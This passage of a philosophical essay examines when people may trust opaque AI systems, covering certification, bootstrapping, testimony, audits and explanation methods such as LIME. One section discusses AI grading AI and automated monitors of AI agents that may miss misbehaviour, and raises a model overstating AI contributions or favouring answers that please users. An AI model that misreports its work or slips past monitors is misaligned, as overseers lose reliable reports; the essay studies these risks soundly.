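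Few officers could collect such reasons themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt assign the work to certifiers, institutions that assess systems and their users against recognised standards. Certifiers need what Schmidt and Blatt call a construction model, a document listing the main design choices, the components and how they interact, the problems that developers foresee and what they have done about them. It restores some transparency about how people built the system and where it might fail, but not about how it reached each result. Certifiers can also run something like clinical trials, and should check the users' training. Schmidt and Blatt think that trust in certifiers is unlikely to be reasonable where people can't criticise them freely. How much reason a certificate gives an officer to trust the system also depends on when it is reasonable to take an expert's word.

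### Being able to inspect and contest an answer

A certificate gives the user a reason to trust a system in general. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026), in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, go further and set conditions for relying on a particular output. The system must make its limits clear, it must not discount what particular groups of people know, and the user must be able in practice to inspect, question and contest the answer. They call this last condition epistemic access. Each condition is necessary, however well the system meets the others. They assume accuracy from the start, so a highly accurate system can still fail these conditions.

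They derive the access condition partly from the philosopher Edward Craig's account of a good informant, who must be competent and show some sign of competence that an enquirer can detect. Norman's hunches lack such a sign. In a generative AI system, access means that users can see whether the evidence supports a claim, find out why the system chose that evidence, and correct the answer when something is wrong.

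Source citations don't guarantee any of this. Karnatak and colleagues cite an evaluation by Magesh and colleagues of three AI tools for legal research, which gave hallucinated responses to between 17% and 33% of the queries. Some of those responses cited real sources that didn't support the claim. A lawyer can quickly check whether a case exists, but to check whether it supports a claim, she has to read it and work out what the court decided. Users can also study a system's signals and still go wrong because the signals are misleading. Karnatak and colleagues call this misinformed deference, and the doctor with the forged report is an extreme case of it.

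This differs from requiring transparency about a model's inner workings, since the lawyer needs to see only the evidence for the claim. It is still a demanding condition. The skin model, for instance, prints one word and gives the doctor no evidence to inspect. Karnatak and colleagues apply the condition to classifiers whose outputs people treat as authoritative, so the doctor's reliance on the model would seem unwarranted even if it were right 99.9% of the time and she knew it. That is hard to accept, since doctors rely heavily on laboratory results whose chemistry they can't examine.

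Their cases don't settle the matter either. The legal tools were often wrong, so the cases show only that access is valuable when a system makes many mistakes that a user could catch. To show that access is always necessary, we would need a case where a system is extremely reliable, the user has good evidence that it is, and reliance still seems unwarranted. It is easier to defend the weaker condition that the less a user knows about how often a system is right, the more she needs to be able to examine its answers.

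### Why a source cannot vouch for itself

Karnatak and colleagues also discuss *Mata v. Avianca*, in which two American lawyers submitted a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. After others questioned whether the cases existed, one lawyer asked ChatGPT, which answered that they were real. The court sanctioned both lawyers. It is obviously a mistake to check a source by asking it whether it is right, but philosophers have found it hard to say which theories of justification rule this out.

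The standard example is Jonathan Vogel's, which Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, sets out as a problem for reliabilism. Roxanne forms her beliefs about how much petrol is in her car by reading the gauge. It is reliable, but she has no justification for believing that it is, or that it isn't. She then reasons as follows:

1. She looks at the gauge and sees that it reads "full".
2. She believes, because of the gauge, that the tank is full.
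3. She concludes that the gauge was right this time.
4. After doing this for many days, she notes that the gauge has never been wrong and concludes that it is reliable.

Her eyesight and the gauge are both reliable, so the beliefs in the first two steps are justified on a reliabilist view. The third follows from them by logic, and the fourth is an ordinary generalisation from a long record. Yet she has learned nothing about whether the gauge is reliable, because she never compared it with anything else. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. The clause excluding beliefs with defeaters helped with Norman but doesn't obviously help here, since *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity* presents the problem for a version of reliabilism that already includes it.

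Kallestrup (2012), in *Bootstrap and rollback*, explains that Vogel and Cohen aimed the argument at basic knowledge, which a person gets from a reliable source without first knowing that the source is reliable. If basic knowledge is possible, it seems far too easy to learn that a source is reliable. An internalist can say that the mistake came at the second step, because Roxanne shouldn't have believed the gauge without some reason to trust it. Barnett similarly argues that nobody may appeal to a questionable source on any matter, including its own reliability.

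Reliabilists tend to look for the mistake later in the reasoning. *Proper bootstrapping* (*Synthese*, 2013) argues that fairly modest restrictions on this kind of reasoning are enough to save reliabilism. One plausible restriction is that a check must be able to produce evidence against the source. Roxanne's can't, since she would have given the same perfect score to a gauge stuck on "full". If the process is "testing a gauge against itself", it approves every gauge, good or bad, so it isn't a reliable way to find out which are good. This seems a reasonable position for a reliabilist, although it depends on describing the process that way rather than as Roxanne's four separately reliable steps.

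Whichever diagnosis is right, the system's own answers can't supply the reasons that Durán and Formanek ask for. If the doctor counted the skin model as correct each time she believed its answer, it would have a perfect record after a year. The developers' test was informative because it checked the model's answers against diagnoses that didn't come from the model.

The problem is less obvious when one AI model grades another. The two may share training data or habits of judgement, so the grader may miss the errors it is supposed to catch. Karnatak and colleagues describe IatroBench, a test of whether AI models withhold medical help that people need. It collected 3,600 responses from six models to 60 clinical scenarios. A language model acting as judge found no such harm in 73% of the responses that a physician rated as harmful. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance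 and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.045. Without the physician's ratings, more ratings from the same judge might never have revealed the problem.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic built the index from internal records, including Slack messages, and used a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude was leading 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means it could complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervised. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work.

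If Claude or a similar model did any of the rating, that wouldn't be bootstrapping in Roxanne's sense, because the ratings can come out low, as they did in February, and the index measures how much Claude does, not how reliable it is. But a model that tended to overstate what an AI contributed to a project would make the index too high, and asking the same model again wouldn't reveal the error. If a newer model did the August ratings, the change of rater could also explain part of the rise. People could check for both problems by rating a random sample of the same tasks without seeing the model's ratings.

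Monitoring runs into the same difficulty. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic analysed more than 1 billion decisions its AI agents made in August. An automated monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of them, or more than 21,000. That low rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses most of what they do wrong. A separate system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review and passes about 50 to people. These reviewers can find false alarms among the 50, but they can't find what the system missed unless they also read a random sample of unflagged transcripts. If they read 3,000 of those and found nothing wrong, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 unflagged transcripts contained a problem they were able to recognise.

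## Relying on other people's word that a system is reliable

The doctor may know that the skin model was right in 950 of 1,000 test cases, but she has probably never seen the photographs or the diagnoses. Someone at the hospital told her the figure after reading it in the developers' leaflet. Any reason she has to think the model reliable depends on believing these people.

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that it is normal and rational to hold beliefs on other people's word. B has good reasons to believe a claim if B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe it, even if B doesn't understand A's reasons. Hardwig said that after his struggles with first-year calculus he might never be able to follow the evidence for relativity, but he still thought it rational to believe the physicists. People who accepted only what they had checked themselves would end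 up with cruder and less reliable beliefs, because nobody has time to check much.

Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 99-author physics article about an experiment on short-lived "charmed" particles. About fifty physicists spent perhaps fifty person-years collecting the data, and five groups then analysed it to isolate 47 events. Many of the authors could not have said how the team reached a given number in the article. Hardwig concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the team as a whole knows it.

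He added that the chain of people must end with someone who has the evidence. The doctor's chain meets this condition if the developers compared the model's answers with firm diagnoses. If nobody made that comparison, the leaflet is worthless as evidence, however many managers repeat its claim.

Hardwig also argued that B's reasons are not evidence for the claim, because A's evidence gets no stronger when B hears about it. *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence* rejects this. Both views are partly right. The doctor should become more confident in the model when an honest tester tells her its score, so his word is evidence for her. But if ten managers who have read his report also vouch for the model, it has still been tested only once.

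The condition is harder to meet for the belief that *this* mole is benign. A colleague who tells the doctor that a mole is harmless has looked at it and has reasons. When the model classifies the mole as benign, nobody has reasons that concern this mole in particular, and the testers know only how often such classifications are right.

### Taking a source at its word

Hardwig's layperson needs good reasons to believe the expert, but the philosopher Tyler Burge asked for less. He distinguished justification, which involves having reasons, from entitlement, which a person can have without understanding it or being able to call it to mind. Entitlement is therefore an externalist notion, and it covers beliefs like the child's about her cup.

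Burge held that people have a similar entitlement to believe what others tell them. His Acceptance Principle, as Graham (2018), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, states it, entitles a person to accept whatever someone presents to her as true, if she understands it and has no stronger reasons not to. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* sets out the argument:

1. Speech and writing are signs of thought.
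2. Thought is a sign of a rational source.
3. Rational sources can be relied on to present the truth.

In a 1998 paper on computer proof, Burge applied this approach to Appel and Haken's program for the four-colour theorem. He argued that a mathematician can know the theorem from the computer's report on purely rational grounds, without first running experiments on the machine, because the machine uses the same kinds of rational capacity as mathematicians. Similarly, he said, someone halfway through a long proof who remembers proving an earlier step doesn't have to test her memory before going on. Burge later decided that another person's word can't give a purely rational warrant, since the listener has to hear or read it, but he kept the Acceptance Principle.

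*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* accepts Burge's conclusion about Appel and Haken, whose program automated human forms of reasoning. But it argues that language models and other deep networks are too opaque to give us a priori knowledge in the same way, unless they are attached to a program that checks proofs as humans do. Such a program wouldn't help with the skin model, which produces no proofs to check.

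When applied to language models, Burge's view is weakest in its step from meaningful sentences to a rational source. Until recently, only people could write a clear paragraph about a legal case, and those who did had usually read about it. A language model can write one whether or not the case exists. In *Mata v. Avianca*, two lawyers accepted cases that ChatGPT had invented, which were easy to understand. Before such systems existed, *The Ad Verecundiam Fallacy And Appeals To Expert Testimony* (2006) objected that Burge's view can't separate good appeals to authority from fallacious ones.

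Burge's defenders can point to his exception for when there are stronger reasons not to believe a claim, which covers anyone who has heard that chatbots invent cases. But such a person, like the adult Norman, then needs some positive reason to trust her source, which puts her back in the same position as Hardwig's layperson.

A machine may also have no warrant to pass on. Malmgren's *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?* explains that Burge thought taking in another's words preserves a claim without strengthening its warrant. The listener then gets at most the warrant the source had, and some philosophers deny that AI systems have justified beliefs at all. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) set that dispute aside in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a paper from Google. They propose that people should trust AI agents that show competence, make claims others can prove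 wrong, and behave in epistemically virtuous ways. A user would have to find out whether an agent has these properties, so the proposal is closer to Hardwig's view than to Burge's.

The Acceptance Principle is more plausible when applied to the people in the doctor's chain. If a colleague with nothing to sell tells her that the model did well in a trial, she can reasonably believe him without investigating him.

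### Who can answer for an opaque system?

Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that opaque systems break the chain of trust between scientists, even when they work well. She starts from the widely held view that scientists constantly depend on work they can't check, so they have to trust the colleagues who did it. This trust is more than reliance, because a colleague who makes up data betrays the people who relied on her to get it right, while a lamp that fails to light only disappoints its owner. Scientists also control this trust through training, peer review, and records that let others check the work later.

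Scientists use many instruments they don't understand. On this view, that is acceptable as long as someone trustworthy understands the instrument and takes responsibility for it. People who cross a bridge trust its engineers in this way. Nobody fills that role for an essentially opaque AI system, since even its developers can't fully grasp how it reaches its results. Koskinen concludes that scientists' reliance on such systems is blind.

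Koskinen thinks computational reliabilism describes current practice well but doesn't solve this problem, because it treats reliance as if it were trust and leaves out responsibility. Durán has since separated reliance from trust. In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, Durán and Pozzi (2025) define trust as reliance plus an "extra factor", such as responsibility or goodwill, and treat computational reliabilism as an account of reliance. One view they survey is that people trust the designers and developers, not the AI system. Koskinen would object that developers can't take informed responsibility for what they don't understand.

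Koskinen also considers treating a scientist and her AI system as a single agent. The scientist could then perhaps rely on the system as people rely on their own memories, without knowing how it works. Koskinen replies that researchers have to justify their claims publicly, in a way others can examine, whatever went on in their heads. With an opaque system there may be no such justification beyond a rough analysis made afterwards.

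The strongest reply is that scientists already rely on instruments that nobody can answer for in her sense. A trained dog is a better example than a thermometer, whose maker knows that mercury expands when it warms. Biologists use dogs to find the droppings of rare animals, and nobody can follow what happens between the smell and the bark. The biologists can examine any droppings the dog finds, but if it finds nothing and they conclude that the animal is absent, they are relying on the dog alone. That seems reasonable if the dog found 95 of the 100 samples they had hidden as a test. The test results are public, and the trainer can answer for them without being able to explain how the dog recognizes the smell.

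The skin model's developers can answer for it in a similar way. They chose the labels, ran the test and decided how many false alarms to accept for each missed cancer. Nobody chose to make the model worse on rare moles, but the developers can measure the difference and are responsible for selling the model anyway. Koskinen is right that no one can answer for a single verdict, but the developers can answer for the error rate.

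Her argument still has some force where testing is a poor guide. She describes an experiment in which Brown and colleagues printed a small, colourful patch that made image classifiers label any scene containing it as a toaster. It isn't entirely clear why the patch works, and a test on ordinary photographs wouldn't have revealed the weakness. AI systems go wrong in newer and stranger ways than dogs, whose failures trainers know from long experience. Scientists also use AI on questions with no known answers to test it against. Koskinen agrees with the philosopher Eamon Duede that opacity is harmless if the system only suggests an idea and scientists justify it separately, as they did for baricitinib with laboratory tests. She worries about cases where the system's output is itself the justification.

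Duede has also questioned whether the dog or the bridge is the right comparison. His *Instruments, Agents, and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) argues that relying on an instrument and relying on an expert are justified in different ways, and that trust in deep learning can't be reduced to either. The skin model resembles an expert in making judgements that nobody programmed, but it can't defend them to a colleague or lose its reputation. It is manufactured, like an instrument, but its makers have no theory of moles from which to work out how it should behave. If Duede is right, the doctor can't simply borrow the rules for trusting laboratory equipment or those for trusting a consultant, and has to work out which of them still apply.

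### Goldman's tests for a novice

Goldman set out such rules for human experts in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree when she can't judge the subject herself, and listed five kinds of evidence she could use. The doctor might face this problem if the developers call their model safe and a group of dermatologists calls it dangerous, or if two models give opposite diagnoses of the same mole.

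The novice can listen to the *arguments*. Even if she can't follow the technical claims, she can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other avoids them. This has some value in a public dispute between the developers and the dermatologists, but very little when the expert is a language model, which can produce a fluent answer to any objection in seconds, even when the objection is correct.

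The doctor can count how many other experts *agree*. Goldman warned that numbers matter only if the experts are at least partly independent, since followers who repeat a guru's opinion add no evidence for it. This problem is worse with AI. Suppose two skin models each get 5% of photographs wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about one photograph in 400. If they learned from the same photographs and make the same mistakes, both will be wrong on one in 20, and their agreement gives the doctor no further evidence. A human colleague probably makes different mistakes from the model, so his agreement is stronger evidence than a second model's.

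*Credentials* let her rely on other experts' assessments. Even people's credentials can mislead. Durán and Pozzi mention Zholia Alemi, who worked as a psychiatrist for over 20 years without a medical qualification. A medical exam covers a small part of what a doctor does, and examiners assume that someone who passes can also do the rest. That assumption is much less safe for an AI model. A model's certificate also applies only to the version tested, which an update may replace.

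Evidence of *interests* and biases is useful for judging developers, who profit if hospitals trust their model. Hardwig thought such evidence matters more to laypeople than to experts, because experts can test an argument whoever makes it. By that standard, a novice should be a little wary of a framework for trusting AI that comes from a company that builds it, even if specialists find the framework sound. Such evidence is harder to apply to the system itself. A model doesn't gain financially from being trusted, but its training may still have favoured answers that please users or suit its maker, and a novice has no easy way to find out.

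The best evidence that a system is reliable is its track record. Goldman pointed out that a novice can't check the calculations behind a predicted eclipse, but she can see whether the eclipse happens. AI systems are easier to test this way than people, because the same model can answer thousands of questions with known answers. The doctor could keep her own record, but it would grow very slowly. If one "benign" answer in 940 is wrong and she gets 200 such answers a year, she will send home a patient with a melanoma about once every five years, and she will learn of it only if someone tells her. To estimate an error rate this low, she needs results from many clinics, which means relying on the people who collected them.

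### What an outside audit can vouch for

Some of the people who vouch for a system can work outside the company that sells it. As of late 2026, outside assurance for AI includes evaluators such as METR. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and California has a register of auditors. Schmidt and Blatt have also proposed independent certifiers. A listing on a register is some evidence about the auditor, depending on what auditors must prove to be listed, but it is not direct evidence about the systems they examine.

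The value of an audit depends on its place in Hardwig's chain. An auditor who reads the developers' test report and confirms that they followed their own procedures can catch carelessness or fraud, but he adds no new evidence of how often the model is right. He does add such evidence if he runs the model on photographs the developers have never seen, but only for that version and that kind of photograph. Neither audit shows that the model will do as well in the doctor's clinic, or that a particular mole is benign. An audit of a company's safety procedures may not measure accuracy at all, so before the doctor counts an audit as a reason to believe the model, she has to find out what the auditor checked and who chose and paid him.

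## When an explanation adds justification

An outside audit gives the doctor, at best, a success rate for moles of a certain kind. An explanation seems to give her information about the one mole on her screen. Suppose the hospital adds the coloured patch to the skin model's display. When the model classifies a mole as benign, she also sees a green patch over its even, rounded border. She finds this reassuring, whether or not it gives her more justification.

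### How LIME explains an answer

The green patch is a post-hoc explanation, meaning that a second method produces it after the model has given its answer. A well-known method of this kind is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It treats the model as a black box, so it works on any classifier. On the doctor's photograph it would go through these steps:

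1. Divide the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Make thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run the skin model on every copy and record the probability it gives to "benign".
4. Give more weight to the copies that are most like the original.
5. Fit a simple formula to the results, in which each visible patch adds or subtracts a fixed amount and only a few patches (say, ten) may count.

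Suppose the photograph has only three patches: the mole's border, its centre and the surrounding skin. The model gives "benign" a probability of 0.96 for the full photograph, 0.60 without the border, 0.94 without the centre and 0.95 without the surrounding skin. The formula that fits these four results starts at 0.57 and adds 0.36 for the border, 0.02 for the centre and 0.01 for the skin, so the program colours the border.

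With thousands of copies no simple formula fits perfectly, so LIME looks for the formula *g* that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))²

Here *f*(*z*) is the model's probability for the altered copy *z*, and the weight π(*z*) shrinks as the copy becomes less like the original. The formula describes the model's behaviour only near this photograph, and a photograph of a different mole would have a different formula.

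Ribeiro and colleagues point out that such a formula can miss the reason for a model's output. If a model calls pictures "retro" because of a sepia tint, no single patch explains the label, since the tint covers the whole picture. LIME would have the same difficulty if the skin model reacted to a camera's colour cast.

They also tested LIME's faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation identifies what produced the output. They trained classifiers that used at most ten words to judge each book or DVD review, so they knew which words the explanation should include. On average, LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. This is good evidence that LIME is faithful for simple models, but those models can be understood without it. Nobody has a list of the correct features for a large image network, so applying the result there is extrapolation.

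Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that post-hoc explanations must be wrong somewhere, because if a simple formula matched the black box everywhere, the formula could replace it. An explanation can also match a model's outputs while misdescribing how it works. In her example, a model predicts arrests from age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. An explanation model could reproduce its predictions fairly accurately with the rule "this person will be arrested because they are black", although the original model never used race. She proposes calling such results summaries of predictions rather than explanations.

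Her alternative is a model that people can read from the start. One example predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial system used in American courts, which needs more than 130 factors. A judge who reads the rules can see what they leave out. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

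Rudin had never found a high-stakes problem that required a black box. Her experience is mostly with data like ages and prior arrests, where each item has a clear meaning. She grants that deep networks are much more accurate on images, though she thinks some image models can be made partly interpretable without losing accuracy. The doctor may therefore have no interpretable model as accurate as the one she uses. For cases like the doctor's, *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate explanation can improve users' understanding of how a system behaves and help clinicians justify their decisions.

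### Does the explanation need an explanation?

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, make a more general objection. Suppose algorithm A classifies skin cancers, and a second algorithm, P, produces a heat map showing how a mole's size, shape and colour led to A's answer. A doctor needs a reason to believe that the map represents what happened inside A. P may ignore variables that matter or group things in a misleading way. P may also be as opaque as A, and an explanation of P would need a justification too. Durán and Jongsma conclude that transparency only moves the problem of opacity to another algorithm. Their *Response to our reviewers* (2021) calls this the algorithm regress and presents computational reliabilism as free of it.

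They are right that a heat map isn't evidence of its own accuracy. But a computational reliabilist can't easily justify demanding that somebody survey P. The theory allows the doctor to believe A's answers without surveying A, provided that A is reliable. By the same standard, she may believe P's heat maps without surveying P, provided that they usually show correctly what influenced A. A faithfulness test would check this. Computational reliabilism also faces a regress, since Durán and Formanek admitted that they couldn't say where their own chain of checks ends.

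The regress also doesn't affect Rudin's arrest rules, because they involve no second algorithm. Durán and Jongsma question interpretable models by asking whether building them would defeat the purpose of having AI. This worry is about lost accuracy, so it doesn't apply where an interpretable model is as accurate as an opaque one.

In *Transparent AI: reliabilist and proud*, Mishra (2021) welcomes the reliabilist approach but thinks Durán and Jongsma underrate transparency because they conflate different types of opacity. In machine learning, opacity usually means a mismatch between optimisation over a huge number of dimensions and the scale at which people reason. If that is what they mean, Mishra sees no reason why transparency methods couldn't overcome it. LIME's short list of patches seems to reduce the mismatch, even though nobody can check all the arithmetic behind it.

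Durán and Jongsma's position is unclear. They say that computational reliabilism doesn't require transparency, but later call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that a black box is reliable. Their theory works better if transparency is one reliability indicator among several, useful where it is available. Durán allows something like this in a footnote to his later chapter. He says that someone who defends post-hoc explanations could use them to argue that Wu and Zhang's face classifier ignored scientifically important aspects of the photographs.

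### Faults that a test score can hide

As the footnote describes, explanations have so far been best at supplying defeaters. The usual example is a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier, using 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of its answers, including one misclassified wolf and one misclassified husky, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Ten students trusted the classifier. After LIME highlighted the parts of each picture that mattered to the classifier's answer, only three did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible factor rose from 12 to 25.

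The design of this experiment favored explanations, because the students saw only a bad model and any loss of trust counted as an improvement. It doesn't show whether explanations would also have reduced their trust in a good model.

In a better case from the same paper, the fault came from the data. A classifier sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and got 94.0% right on posts held back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The researchers then removed many such features, which lowered the test score to 88.6%. But on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects, the original classifier was right 57.3% of the time and the cleaned version 69.0%. People recruited online, who weren't experts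 in machine learning, were good at picking the better classifier from the explanations, even though the test scores favoured the other one.

Alvarado complained that when errors are unexplained, we have little idea which changes will cause more of them. Explanations can partly solve this problem. For example, someone who knows that a classifier depends on message headers can predict, without testing it, that it will do badly on texts that lack them.

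Durán used the pneumonia case to illustrate the value of scrutiny, but it also shows how a readable model can be useful. Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe the case in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. In the mid-1990s, researchers were trying to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models they could train, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method. Nobody ever saw the asthma rule inside the neural network. It came from a rule-based system trained on the same problem, which produced it in a form anyone could read: patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was very effective.

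The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to fix it but decided against using the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. Perhaps pregnant women had also received extra care, and the networks would recommend sending them home.

Their caution looks justified. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an interpretable model on records of 14,199 patients. It adds up a separate risk score for each feature and for a few pairs of features, and users can see each score as a graph. The asthma pattern appeared again, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds heart disease to the list and reports that the team believes the old network had also learned the patterns for chest pain and heart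 disease. Experts can delete or redraw any graph they distrust. The model was at least as accurate as random forests, a standard opaque method, with an AUC of 0.857 against 0.846.

An ordinary accuracy test could not have exposed the asthma problem, because the patients in the test had received the same care as those in the training data. A reliabilist can correctly reply that the model's success rate measured how well it predicted who would die given the usual treatment, when the question was who could safely stay at home. Someone could also have noticed this just by asking how hospitals treat asthmatics, but people thought to ask because they had a rule they could read.

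### The case for accuracy over explanation

*The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) describes the opposite view, which also draws on medicine. It groups the philosopher London with Durán and Jongsma as reliabilists who hold that accuracy matters more than explainability. They argue that doctors should judge machine learning models by the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions, which the paper calls a consistency argument. If a drug is acceptable once trials have shown that it helps, whether or not anyone knows how it works, then a model can be acceptable on the same basis.

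Doctors often use effective treatments that they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before they understood its mechanism, and they still don't know why lithium stabilises mood. Treatments can also fail despite a good explanation. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because it seemed obvious that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that this was false. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although the people who developed them presumably had reasons to expect success. On this view, a hospital that chooses a less accurate model because it can follow the model's reasoning puts patients at risk for an explanation that may be wrong.

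This is a strong argument against requiring an explanation for everything, but a weaker one for trusting a test score. A drug trial compares the outcomes of patients who get the drug with those of patients who don't, while the skin model's test only compared its answers with existing diagnoses. The pneumonia networks did very well on a test like the skin model's, but patients could have died in a trial where the networks decided who went home. Judging models the way doctors judge drugs would therefore require a trial of the model in use, which is more than most developers mean by accuracy.

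### A test both sides can accept

Both camps care whether the answer is true, so they should be able to agree that an explanation supports an answer only if it is more likely to appear when the answer is right than when it is wrong. Muralidharan, Schaefer and Savulescu (2022) describe a similar idea in *Three observations about justifying AI*. They imagine a black box paired with a second algorithm that gives a medical justification for each answer, much as existing programs can justify calling a bird a Western grebe by citing its long white neck, pointy yellow beak and red eyes. A bad justification would then be evidence that the black box has gone wrong.

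The strength of that evidence depends on how often the explanation looks plausible when the answer is right and how often it does when the answer is wrong. The skin model is right 95% of the time, so before the doctor looks at the coloured patch, the odds that its answer is right are 19 to 1. Suppose the patch looks medically plausible to her for 90% of right answers and also for 90% of wrong ones. Seeing a plausible patch then multiplies the odds by 90/90, which is 1, so she should be as confident as before.

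Now suppose it looks plausible for 90% of right answers but only 30% of wrong ones. Over the 1,000 test photographs, this gives:

| | Answer right | Answer wrong | Chance that the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible patch | 855 | 15 | about 98% |
| Implausible patch | 95 | 35 | about 73% |
| All answers | 950 | 50 | 95% |

A plausible patch multiplies the odds by 90/30, or 3, which makes them 57 to 1. An implausible patch multiplies them by 10/70, or one seventh, which makes them about 2.7 to 1. Averaged over all the photographs, her confidence is still 95%. So if an implausible patch should lower her confidence, a plausible one has to raise it, at least a little, which means that explanations that help expose errors can also help confirm answers.

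The table also shows how the doctor could misuse the patch. If she overruled the model whenever the patch looked implausible, she would correct 35 errors but create 95 new ones, and her success rate would fall from 95% to 89%. Muralidharan and colleagues raise this worry, using lithium as an example. Medical knowledge has gaps, so some of the best decisions will lack a plausible justification, and a doctor who ignored the black box in all such cases would tend to do worse. She would do much better by sending the 130 implausible cases to a dermatologist. If he were always right, only the 15 errors with plausible patches would remain.

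Sometimes the evidence is real but doesn't change what she does. In the clinic where 1% of moles are malignant, the model's "benign" answers were wrong about once in 940. If the rates of 90% and 30% also hold for those answers, an implausible patch raises the chance of a missed cancer to about 1 in 135. That is seven times as high, but still below the 1 in 100 at which a biopsy becomes worthwhile.

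Many explanations probably fail the test. Rudin shows two heat maps for one photograph of a dog, one marking the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". The two maps look almost the same. Such maps tend to highlight edges, whatever the answer. People who demonstrate a method often show only the map for the correct answer, which looks convincing until one sees the maps for other answers.

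LIME can have a similar problem. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a network that mistook an acoustic guitar for an electric one, and LIME highlighted the fretboard. They write that this kind of explanation increases trust in the classifier even when its top answer is wrong, because it shows that the classifier isn't behaving unreasonably. That may be a fair point about the classifier, but the highlighted fretboard was misleading evidence about this answer because it made a mistake look sensible.

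To learn the two rates, the developers would have to show doctors patches for answers already known to be right or wrong, without saying which were which. The skin model's test contains only 50 wrong answers. If the patch looked plausible for 15 of them, the true rate could be from about 19% to 44%. If the rate for right answers is accurate, the doctor's confidence after seeing a plausible patch should then be between 97.5% and 99%. We can't tell from this arithmetic whether doctors would adjust their confidence by roughly the right amount.

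This test does not require faithfulness. A patch that misrepresents what the model did could pass if it happened to look odd more often on wrong answers, and a perfectly faithful patch would fail if doctors couldn't tell good reasons from bad ones. Rudin goes too far when she argues that if a tenth of a method's explanations are wrong, nobody can trust either the explanations or the black box. A source that is right nine times in ten still provides evidence, and a bad explanation doesn't lower the model's test score. Faithfulness matters because rates measured on one set of photographs have to hold for the next. If the patch shows what influenced the model's answer, we have a reason to expect that errors caused by bad evidence will keep looking odd.

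### Reasons people want for other purposes

A person can have good reasons to want an explanation even if it doesn't make the answer more probable. One is to learn about the subject. Rudin stresses that explaining a model is different from explaining how the world works, but the first can help with the second, as when the asthma rule drew attention to how well intensive care was working. Muralidharan and colleagues worry that doctors who receive answers without justifications will stop learning. They also think that a doctor who understands a patient's condition can cope with unexpected developments, while a black box may be reliable only in familiar conditions.

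People also use explanations to contest decisions. Kathryn, whose pets' medicines raised her opioid risk score, needed to know which prescriptions the program had counted. A list of them would have helped her even if such lists did not make the scores more accurate. An explanation used this way has to be faithful to the program, because a plausible but invented reason would have led her to look for the error in the wrong place. Rudin noted in 2018 that European data protection rules left it unclear whether an explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model.

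Some people also think that patients are simply owed reasons. Muralidharan and colleagues imagine a hospital telling a patient that it can't say exactly why she is ineligible for chemotherapy, but that its algorithm is rarely wrong. Most people would find this unsatisfactory. One concern they raise is that a decision nobody can connect with the patient's condition may be poorly supported by the evidence in her case. A reliabilist can answer this by showing that the algorithm's error rate is low enough. Their other concern is what the decision took into account. It may have been based only on whether chemotherapy would prolong her life, when she wanted it for the quality of the time she had left. The algorithm could predict every patient's survival correctly and still leave out what mattered to her. Muralidharan and colleagues argue that doctors can correct this without seeing inside the algorithm,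 but that they must be able to give good reasons for the treatment they recommend.

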